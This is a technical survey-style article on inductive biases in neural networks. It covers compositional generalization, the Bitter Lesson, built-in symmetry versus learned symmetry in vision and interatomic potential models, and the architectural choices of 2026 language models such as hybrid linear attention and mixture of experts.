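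The training languages included only operations with outputs of two to eight circles. The transformer could learn to repeat a colour five times, but not once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new transformers on languages without operations of length four, and these did not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included lengths three and five. They didn't test people on these cases, but they argue that people would fill such a gap easily.

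### Does scale teach combination?

Nobody trains a large language model on SCAN-like episodes alone, so the practical question is whether enough ordinary data has the same effect. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this with artificial tasks made by combining $K$ modules out of $M$. Each module is a matrix $\Theta_k$, and a task adds up several of them in different strengths $z_k$ to produce the function

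$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k:\,z_k \neq 0} z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that produces the output. A plain feed-forward network received the input $x$ and a description of the combination, and had to give the right output for combinations it had never seen.

Networks that were large enough and had trained on enough combinations succeeded, even though no part of their architecture corresponded to a module. Redhardt and colleagues give a reason this is possible. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, so a network that memorized each combination would have to grow enormously. They prove that a network that combines the modules needs a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, $M$. If training tends toward simpler solutions,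 it should be more likely to find this one as $M$ rises, though they don't prove that it does.

Success depended on which combinations the training data contained. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. Otherwise several rules for combining modules fit the training data equally well, and no network could identify the correct one. Networks did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. The "jump" test in SCAN breaks a similar condition, since the verb never occurs with "twice" or "left" in training. Redhardt and colleagues could guarantee good coverage because they generated the tasks themselves, but they note that nobody knows how to check it for real data. Transformers also needed fewer training tasks than plain feed-forward networks, so the architecture still affected how much data was necessary.

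Other studies also found that variety matters more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that image models learned to recognize new combinations of concepts when the training set contained more concepts and more combinations, but not when it only contained more images. \*-CFQ (2020), which studied questions about a database, found that new combinations remained difficult at every training size, although errors kept falling as the data grew.

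Researchers disagree about whether Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks still holds. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic combination. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, and that both practice and scale have helped narrow it. It also points out that people don't follow rules perfectly, so a network trained on symbolic tasks may be a better model of people than a strict symbol system.

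Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an answer. Someone who wants to use a language model only needs it to handle new combinations reliably, so evidence from large and varied training sets is relevant. Goodale and Mascarenhas want to know why a mind that understands one of the two sentences about Ann and Bill must also understand the other, and test scores cannot settle that. If systematicity comes from data, some training sets should produce learners that lack it, as Goodale and Mascarenhas's did. People might also acquire it through learning. Lake and Baroni note that children get better at combining words as they grow up, and that mathematics and programming take years of practice. In that case, what all children hear and practise, as well as how their minds are built, would explain why nobody understands only one of the two sentences.

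## Do built-in assumptions still help when data and compute are plentiful?

A transformer can learn an assumption from its training data that its architecture lacks, as Lake and Baroni's did when it learned that verbs are interchangeable. AI developers now have far more data and computing power than ten years ago. A designer who knows an exact fact about a problem, such as that a molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, can build it into the network, or leave it out and rely on a larger network and more examples.

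### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building knowledge in is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation are ultimately the most effective by a large margin. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve performance. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so the amount available grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

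Sutton's evidence is historical. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but adds that researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

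In the essay, Sutton argues that designers should stop building in simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the world's complexity is endless. He thinks they should build in only methods that can discover such things, and he names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit.

One of Sutton's examples fits this advice badly. He praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself a built-in symmetry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), published the same month as Sutton's essay. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks to cope with shifted images, and that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved into the design of networks and data sets.

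Physicists and chemists have a different objection. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Sutton's essay with a reply called *The Bittersweet Lesson* and related arguments, which hold that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the physical world, unlike the rules of thumb in an old chess program. This seems right, because Sutton's reason for leaving knowledge out is that it is always incomplete, and the rule that physics works the same way in every direction is complete. But a true assumption may still not be worth building in if it makes the network slow or hard to train.

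Sutton has since applied the lesson to language models, which many people regard as its best example. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### What a symmetry is worth in examples

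Suppose a learner must label 3 × 3 grids of black and white squares, and turning a grid by 90° never changes its label. There are $2^9 = 512$ grids, but only 140 if rotations of the same grid count as one. A lookup table needs 140 labels with the symmetry built in and 512 without it, about 3.7 times as many. The ratio is less than 4, the number of rotations, because some grids, such as the all-black one, look the same after a turn. In general, a symmetry with $n$ transformations can cut the number of examples needed by a factor of up to $n$.

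Data augmentation supplies the same knowledge with the same 140 labels. The designer adds rotated copies of the labeled grids, which brings the training set back to 512 grids without new labels. Each pass then processes 3.7 times as many grids, so augmentation reduces labeling but increases computation.

Whether transformed copies of the training data can practically replace a built-in symmetry depends on the symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how many copies are needed to cover each symmetry for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. They used a resolution of 0.1 ångström (Å), a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond, because they assumed that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves that far.

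| Symmetry | Copies needed | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (every atom moves to the opposite side of the centre) | 2 | built in or learned |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | built in or learned |
| Translation within a box 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 | built in |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ | built in |

The figure for rotation is the number of 0.1 Å patches on a sphere of radius 4 Å, $4\pi \cdot 4^2 / 0.1^2$. It counts the positions the outermost atom can take but not the rotations of the other atoms about the axis through it, which would multiply the figure by about 250. Training doesn't need every rotated copy, though, because networks interpolate between orientations and a large data set already contains similar groups of atoms facing different ways. Interpolation would not make it practical to learn $10^{32}$ orderings of the atoms. Attention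 without positional encoding already has permutation symmetry, and using only the distances and directions between atoms gives translation symmetry, so only rotation and inversion are in serious dispute.

### Images

In vision, the disputed assumptions are the locality and shift equivariance of convolutional networks. The vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* introduced in 2020, mostly drops them. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and treats each patch as a token. The architecture doesn't specify that patch 15 is directly below patch 1, so the network has to learn the layout of the image from data.

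On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers trained without strong regularization scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The transformers did better when both kinds of network were first trained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned. The largest transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a quarter of the computation. Hybrids, which put convolutional layers in front of a transformer, did slightly better than pure transformers at small computing budgets, but the difference vanished at large ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that, in general, a strong bias helps when data are scarce and limits the network when they are abundant.

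Later work weakened both halves of that conclusion. For scarce data, *Training data-efficient image transformers* (Touvron and colleagues, 2020) trained the same basic transformer on ImageNet alone, with heavy augmentation and regularization, and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. Much of the original deficit had therefore come from the training recipe. Better recipes also helped convolutional networks, and *ResNet strikes back* (2021) raised the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 from about 76% to 80.4% without changing its design. So comparing an old convolutional network with a new transformer mixes the effect of architecture with that of years of progress in training.

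*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) reports training convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers trained with similar compute, so the locality built into convolutions had not held them back. The best network reached 90.4%. The test covers one kind of task, and it doesn't measure one advantage of transformers, which can process images and text together with the same components.

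The largest vision models are now transformers. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) is a vision transformer with seven billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta then trained smaller networks, some of them convolutional, to imitate it for uses where speed matters. Convolution is still used to make small networks efficient, and there is little evidence that it is a handicap at scale.

### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

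AlphaFold, a series of programs from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. AlphaFold 2 (2021) built rotation and translation symmetry into the part that places the atoms. It gave each amino acid its own set of axes and positioned a few points relative to them. The attention scores between two amino acids depended partly on the distances between their points. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change these distances, so the scores stay the same and the predicted shape rotates with the input.

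AlphaFold 3 (2024) removed the axes based on amino acids that AlphaFold 2 used to build in rotation and translation symmetry. Its final part is an ordinary attention network that learns to remove noise from atom positions, working directly on their coordinates. For each training example, the compute-heavy first part of the program runs once, and the final part then trains on 48 copies with different random rotations, translations and noise. This augmentation takes little extra compute because the copies share the first part's output. The AlphaFold 3 paper gives simplicity as the reason for the change, and notes that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's final part had reduced accuracy only modestly. The simpler design also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules, for which axes based on amino acids don't work.

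AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on many kinds of molecular complex, but the two programs differ in data, training objective and scope, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of equivariance. Many biological molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the new design no longer guarantees that a prediction has the correct one. On a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness. AlphaFold 3 also still has some built-in structure, since it updates its description of each pair of molecular units using a third unit, an idea from the geometry of triangles.

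### Equivariance at matched compute

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two transformers trained with the same amount of computation. The task used simulated objects that fall and collide. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third. One network was a standard transformer. The other used internal vectors that represent geometric objects such as points and directions, which makes it equivariant to rotation, translation and reflection. The researchers tried training budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps.

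The lowest loss that each design could reach with $C$ operations followed a power law:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}} .$$

The two exponents agree within their uncertainty, so extra computation improves both designs at about the same rate. The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout. By these formulas, a standard transformer needs about twelve times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with $10^{18}$ operations.

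That advantage may be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations where a standard transformer performs a few large ones. Most of a twelvefold advantage could disappear unless someone writes faster code for the equivariant network.

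The researchers also varied the amount of data while fixing compute at $10^{18}$ operations. In the most extreme case, the network trained on the same examples 600,000 times. With little data, the equivariant transformer did far better than a standard transformer trained without data augmentation. When the researchers augmented the standard transformer's data with random transformations, it matched the equivariant one after thousands of passes.

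Both networks in this study had other built-in assumptions. They treated the pieces of the objects as a set, and they moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved results substantially in early tests.

### Forces between atoms

The largest body of evidence concerns interatomic potentials, programs that take the elements and positions of atoms and predict their total energy and the force on each one. Their training labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations. The task is a good test of built-in assumptions because its symmetries are exact. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. The training data have also grown quickly, and the public dataset Open Molecules 2025 has more than 100 million calculations.

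Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four graph network designs on 34 million of these molecules. In all four, each atom exchanges messages only with nearby atoms. They fitted the loss to $F\,C^{-\gamma}$, where a larger exponent $\gamma$ means that the loss falls faster as computation $C$ increases. The last column follows from the exponent, since halving the loss takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much computation.

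| Network | How it treats geometry | Exponent $\gamma$ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | no rotational constraint | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | only distances and angles, among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | finer directional patterns that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | about 6 times |

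The advantage of equivariance grew with scale in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment, whereas it was a constant factor in Brehmer and colleagues'. The architectures ranked the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware. Adding a penalty for predictions that break the symmetry, computed on five transformed copies of each molecule, made training take six times as much compute and did not change the scaling exponent. With only 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, augmentation stopped the plain network from overfitting, but the gap between it and the equivariant eSEN kept widening.

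However, the plain network in this study is a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because their training was unstable, and the plain message-passing network got worse when they made it deeper. The exponents may therefore reflect how that particular network scales as much as the effect of symmetry. The designs also differ in more than symmetry, since GemNet-OC combines information from more atoms at once than EGNN does.

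Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a standard transformer with a billion weights, no list of neighbouring atoms and no built-in rotational symmetry. They compared it with an eSEN network of six million weights, trained on the same four million molecules with roughly the same number of operations, about $10^{20}$.

| | eSEN | Standard transformer |
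|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time for one prediction, 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | about 32,000 | about 42,000 |

The transformer's energy predictions were 9% better but its force predictions were 41% worse, although Kreiman and colleagues describe the accuracies as matching. Simulations of moving atoms depend on the forces. Still, the transformer, a general-purpose network, came far closer to matching than the exponents of the plain message-passing network would suggest, and it ran faster despite having more than 150 times as many weights.

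The transformer also learned much of the structure that designers normally build in. When a molecule rotated, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. In early layers, attention fell steeply with distance and faded at 6 to 12 Å, the range at which graph networks usually cut off interactions. In later layers, isolated atoms attended to more distant atoms than crowded ones did, which a fixed cutoff doesn't allow.

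A transformer can also have the symmetry built in without being slow. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) constrains an otherwise standard transformer to be equivariant to a finite set of rotations, such as the twelve that map a tetrahedron onto itself. After 80 passes through the data each, the transformer had a force error of 9.33 against eSEN's 12.64 and an energy error of 63.84 against 107.78, while processing 2.6 times as many atoms in the same time. The two networks may use different amounts of computation per pass, but the transformer's higher speed suggests that its lower errors didn't come from using more. Much of the extra computation that critics attribute to symmetry may come from the specialized operations of older equivariant networks.

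### When the advantage disappears

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a built-in bias lost its benefit as training data increased. The network applies attention among neighbouring atoms, then among all atoms. It learns rotational symmetry from data. One optional aid supplies the angles between neighbouring atoms, and another supplies distances to all atoms. The researchers trained the network at two sizes, with and without the aids, on 4 million and on 102 million molecules. In the table, energy errors are in meV per atom and force errors in meV/Å.

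| Weights and training molecules | Energy error, with aids | Energy error, without | Force error, with aids | Force error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million, 4 million | 1.46 | 1.75 | 9.35 | 10.21 |
| 85 million, 4 million | 1.16 | 1.25 | 6.88 | 7.55 |
| 35 million, 102 million | 0.85 | 0.98 | 6.61 | 7.22 |
| 85 million, 102 million | 0.67 | 0.64 | 5.10 | 5.23 |

For the larger network on the larger data set, removing the aids improved energy predictions slightly, made force predictions only 2.5% worse, and made the network 3.6 times as fast at prediction. A designer with a fixed budget could use that speed to run a bigger network, which would probably more than make up for the lost accuracy. More data alone didn't replace the aids, since the smaller network still needed them with 102 million molecules. The runs on 102 million molecules also processed about three times as many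 examples in total (ten passes over the data, against 80 over the smaller set), so the table mixes the effect of more data with that of more training.

Attention among all atoms, by contrast, still helped on 102 million molecules. Without it and the aids, the larger network's energy error was 0.96 instead of 0.64. A network that looks only at neighbours never receives some information about distant atoms, and more data can't make up for that. In the terms of the report's first section, the aids supply a soft preference, while a strict limit on distance is a hard one.

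Qu and colleagues left several assumptions in place. The network treats atoms as a set, uses only relative positions, and adds up contributions from individual atoms to get the total energy. It also computes forces as the gradient of the energy,

$$F = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x},$$

so that a simulated molecule can't gain energy from nowhere. They describe energy conservation as harder to learn than rotation, and the experience of Bigi and colleagues supports this. Predicting forces directly is two to three times as fast, but networks that do so often perform worse in practical calculations even when their test errors are equal or lower. Bigi and colleagues recommend it mainly for the early part of training, followed by fine-tuning with forces computed as gradients. The assumption can go in at the end, when it costs less.

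### What exact symmetry costs

Bigi and colleagues' Point-Edge Transformer (PET) learns rotation from randomly rotated examples. A version with 730 million weights nearly matched eSEN on a benchmark for identifying which proposed crystals are stable, scoring 0.924 against eSEN's 0.925 on a combined measure of precision and recall. On a set of small molecules, another version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. This version trained for three times as many passes as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same because each pass required less.

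An exact symmetry can also rule out functions that a task needs. Equivariant networks usually describe the directions around an atom with a series of patterns, from coarse to fine. Longer series need much more computation, so designers cut them short. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this cutoff on gold crystals in which each atom's neighbours form a nearly perfect octahedron. The coarse patterns almost cancel out there, and combining them can't recover the fine ones. An equivariant network called MACE learned from one crystal of 64 atoms and then predicted electronic properties of 99 others. For quantities finer than its longest pattern, it often did no better than predicting zero. PET, an unconstrained network with a similar number of weights, handled all of them. A longer series fixed MACE's predictions,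 but PET was still 1.7 times as fast as this larger MACE at the smallest size.

A model that learns rotational symmetry from data makes small errors that depend on the molecule's orientation. These errors were smaller in larger PET models, and averaging the outputs of $N$ separately trained models reduced them by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. They were minor for most predicted quantities, but still made up at least half of the remaining error for the finest details of the electron density. For one molecule, a fluorinated aniline, the match between predicted and reference spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation.

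To test whether PET's worst spectra came from its lack of built-in rotational symmetry, Abbott and colleagues averaged its predictions over many orientations. Averaging appreciably improved the result for only one molecule. Most failures involved chemistry that was rare in training, such as a family of phosphorus compounds with a single example among 1.66 million molecular structures. An equivariant network would handle that example in every orientation, but it would still have only one example of the family to learn from.

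### What scale changes

These studies disagree about how the value of built-in symmetry changes as computation grows. It held steady in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment and rose in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, while the geometric aids in Qu and colleagues' network came to help little or not at all. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of plain network for comparison. Built-in rotational symmetry gives a modest advantage or none over a transformer that trains well on modern hardware, as in the work of Kreiman, Qu and Bigi and their colleagues. No one has compared all these designs on the same task with the same training time, which would settle the question.

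A constant relative advantage can stop mattering as compute grows. In Brehmer and colleagues' fits, the difference between the two networks' losses shrinks about eightfold as the budget grows from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, although the ratio hardly changes. With enough compute, either network will meet a fixed standard of accuracy, and someone who needs only that will choose the one that is faster or easier to maintain. The ratio still matters to someone who needs the lowest possible error or pays heavily for computation.

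The advantage of built-in symmetry can be decisive when data are scarce. Creed and colleagues warn that flexible transformers may need more examples when they train from scratch on a small labelled set, and each label can require a computationally demanding quantum calculation. Fine-tuning a pretrained model can help. Bigi and colleagues started with a PET model that had already learned the symmetry from a very large set of materials, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set. Its error was half that of a model trained on the small set alone, and it needed less than a twentieth of the training passes.

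Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz reported in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (November 2026) that the most accurate general-purpose potentials were still graph networks. Whether or not these networks build in rotational symmetry, they connect each atom only to its neighbours and ignore the order in which the atoms are listed. Large data sets have made it practical to learn rotational symmetry, which takes thousands of rotated copies, but not to learn that the order of atoms is irrelevant. Designers have little reason to try, because attention handles this without extra computation.

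## What is built into the language models of 2026, and does one design suit every task?

Language models have become more complicated, although Sutton's argument implies that designs trained on trillions of tokens should have stayed simple. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls that the models Meta built in 2022 and 2023 were simple stacks of repeated transformer modules. Today's models mix several kinds of attention and send each token through only part of the network. Barber compares this change to the earlier development of recommendation systems, whose designers had to keep adding capability while keeping the systems affordable to run.

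Developers' reports on openly released models mostly support this. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of such designs by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, listed 102 models by September 2026. Most of the design changes since 2017 save memory or computation, but several also change the model's inductive bias.

### Attending to less

With full attention, a model generating text must keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. To reduce this memory, several query heads can share one set of keys and values. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its Qwen3.5 model has 32 query heads but only two key-value heads, each 256 numbers wide, so each token adds 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers in every full-attention layer. Only 15 of the 60 layers use full attention, so their keys and values for a text of 262,144 tokens take about 8 GB at 16 bits per number. With no sharing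 and full attention in every layer, they would take about 515 GB.

Designers usually combine sliding-window attention layers, which cover only recent tokens, with some layers that cover the whole context. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, has both kinds. Its global layers also share keys and values more heavily, with four key-value heads against 16 in the local layers (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*). A window is a hard limit within its layer, so a token outside it can influence that layer's output only through other layers.

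A model with sparse attention can still attend to distant tokens. The Qwen team describes one version in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), its report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A small additional network averages the keys in each block of four neighbouring tokens and scores the blocks against each query. The attention layer then reads only the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus the latest unfinished block.

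This attention is designed for speed. On a text of a million tokens, it ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading the prompt and 4.9 times as fast when writing. The average score on eight general tests rose slightly, from 75.9 to 76.8, and the score on a hard test of finding items in a million tokens rose from 20.7 to 26.4. One possible reason is that the softmax divides attention among the 2,048 selected tokens instead of a million, which would dilute it less.

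### Layers with a fixed-size memory

A larger change is to replace most of the attention layers with recurrent ones. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer fifteen times. A Gated DeltaNet layer computes queries, keys and values as attention does, but stores what it has read in a matrix $S$ whose size never changes:

$$e_t = v_t - (\alpha_t S_{t-1})^T k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^T, \qquad y_t = S_t^T q_t .$$

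$\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ how strongly it writes. The layer first looks up the value already stored under the new key, then writes only the difference $e_t$ between the new value and the stored one. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key of length one, and a new token pairs the same key with 5. The error is 2, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$ the layer adds 1.8, and the memory now returns 4.8. Plain linear attention, an older method that only adds, would return 8.

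The Qwen team keeps some full attention because a fixed-size memory can't reproduce every earlier token exactly. Because $\beta$ stays below 1, an update to this memory also can't reverse the sign of a stored value, though it can shrink it. The simplest recurrent layers track parity by reversing the sign of a stored value.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2, a state-space layer, for the same purpose. Mamba-2 needs a constant amount of memory while the model writes, whereas attention needs more with every token (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). The smallest of the three main models, Nemotron 3 Nano, has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers (explained below) and six attention layers (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls the few attention layers "anchors" that move information across the whole text.

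Several teams settled on similar ratios of linear layers to attention layers. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear, an experimental model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best at equal computation with a ratio of three to one, and that one to one came close. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that one to one wastes memory and seven to one loses recall. It also says that removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. These results show which layers the trained network relies on, but a network trained without those layers would have learned to work differently.

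### Does the cheaper design also learn better?

The Qwen team tested the mixture by training three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, and the remaining layers used attention over a 128-token window in one version and Gated DeltaNet in the other. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding window | Gated DeltaNet |
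|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| Multilingual knowledge (MMMLU) | 47.7 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Coding (EvalPlus) | 51.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Coding in many languages (MultiPL-E) | 39.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of all nine tests | 49.9 | 51.2 | 53.8 |

Qwen introduced the Gated DeltaNet layer to save memory, but the version that uses it also beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. The team cautions that the experiment doesn't show which component caused the gain. One candidate is the short convolution that each layer applies to its queries, keys and values. The report calls this convolution "an explicit local inductive bias".

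The advantage may depend on network size. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention in small networks of increasing width. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 at a width of 128, 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512, but softmax attention's was lower by 0.10 at 1,024. Similarly, the geometric aids in Qu and colleagues' atomic networks helped least in the largest setting. In *Olmo Hybrid*, by contrast, the seven-billion-weight hybrid improved faster with scale than the matching transformer. The two language-model studies measured scale differently, and their networks differed in other ways, so the question is open.

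NVIDIA emphasizes speed. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest Nemotron 3 model generates text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, with comparable accuracy. The gap is smallest with Qwen3.5, which, like the Nemotron model, has mostly linear layers. NVIDIA ran its own model with its own serving software and the others with a different program, so the ratios reflect differences in software as well as architecture.

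### Positions in a hybrid model

Most open models have replaced the position vectors of the 2017 transformer with rotary embeddings. The reason was capability, since rotation saves almost no computation. Hybrid models may not need rotary embeddings, because their recurrent layers read tokens in sequence and the attention layers above them already receive vectors that reflect word order.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) states that NVIDIA leaves out positional encodings. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also has none, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

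The Qwen team tried this too and found little difference during pretraining. But after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the version without position embeddings was much more likely to keep writing without stopping, so Qwen kept rotary embeddings in its full-attention layers.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network of the 2017 design with many, called experts. For each token, a small router scores all the experts, the few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3.5 has 512 experts per layer and uses ten of them for each token, plus one that processes every token. The model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights, or 4%, to process each token.

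| Model | Linear or state-space layers | Attention layers | Experts chosen per token | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 23 | 6 | 6 of 128 | none |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 45 | 15 | 10 of 512 | rotary, in attention layers |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 | 24 | 16 of 896 | none |

Developers use mixture of experts to make models more capable without increasing the computation needed to run them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* credits the design with better accuracy using a fraction of the active weights, and *Does the Mixer Matter?* cites scaling studies that found gains from adding experts while holding the active computation constant. Training determines whether an expert specializes in code or punctuation, so the only built-in assumption is that each token needs a small part of the network's knowledge.

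Reading the experts' weights from memory and sending tokens between chips can take longer than the arithmetic. Nemotron 3 Super therefore compresses each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before the experts process it, then expands the result. Each expert needs a quarter of the memory traffic, which lets NVIDIA use four times as many experts.

Comparisons between whole models can't separate the effects of these changes. Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but attributes the gain to the combination of new attention, new residual connections, more experts and better training data. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on eight of fourteen tests with about a ninth of the training computation, but it also combined a new architecture with a new optimizer.

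### Designs that nobody outside can see

All of this describes open models, since the developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their architectures. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on disclosure, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size, components and architecture. Secure Privacy, a privacy software company, summarizes later findings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't disclose the number of weights in their recent models.

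OpenAI and Google document their open models, but these may differ from the ones they sell. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed. Nobody outside those companies can tell how much of the gap comes from architecture, data or the amount of computation.

### What sits outside the network

Developers compensate for a network's fixed weights and limited depth with software around it.

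Retrieval supplies information that the weights lack, such as recent events or a company's private documents. A program searches the web or a document collection and inserts the passages it finds into the prompt. The network then has to find the relevant sentence by its content, which attention is built to do.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Qwen3.5 scored 28.7% without tools and 48.3% with search tools. Newer models score much higher, but this comparison shows how much of a model's score can come from information outside it. Search also changed the ranking of the six models in Qwen's table. Gemini 3 Pro did best without tools, at 37.5%, and Kimi K2.5 did best with them, at 50.2%.

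External memory lets information persist outside the model's context. A program saves notes, summaries or earlier results and decides what to put back, possibly in a later conversation. The rule the program follows matters a good deal. On BrowseComp, a test of long web research, the same Qwen3.5 weights scored 69.0 when the software removed older search results once they passed a set length, and 78.6 under a stricter rule that discarded all of them.

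Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a kind of memory that falls between the network's ordinary weights and external memory. Besides its 125 billion ordinary weights, it has 51 billion in lookup tables, which are kept in the computer's main memory instead of on the AI chip. The model uses the last few tokens to look up a vector in these tables and feeds it into the network's second layer. The table entries are set during training, so they are harder to update than a document collection.

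In experiments on a smaller model, the training error kept falling as the tables grew, but not every test score kept improving. The MATH score rose from 32.5% without tables to 37.4% with small ones, then fell to 35.3% with tables ten times larger. Scores on Chinese-language tests kept rising.

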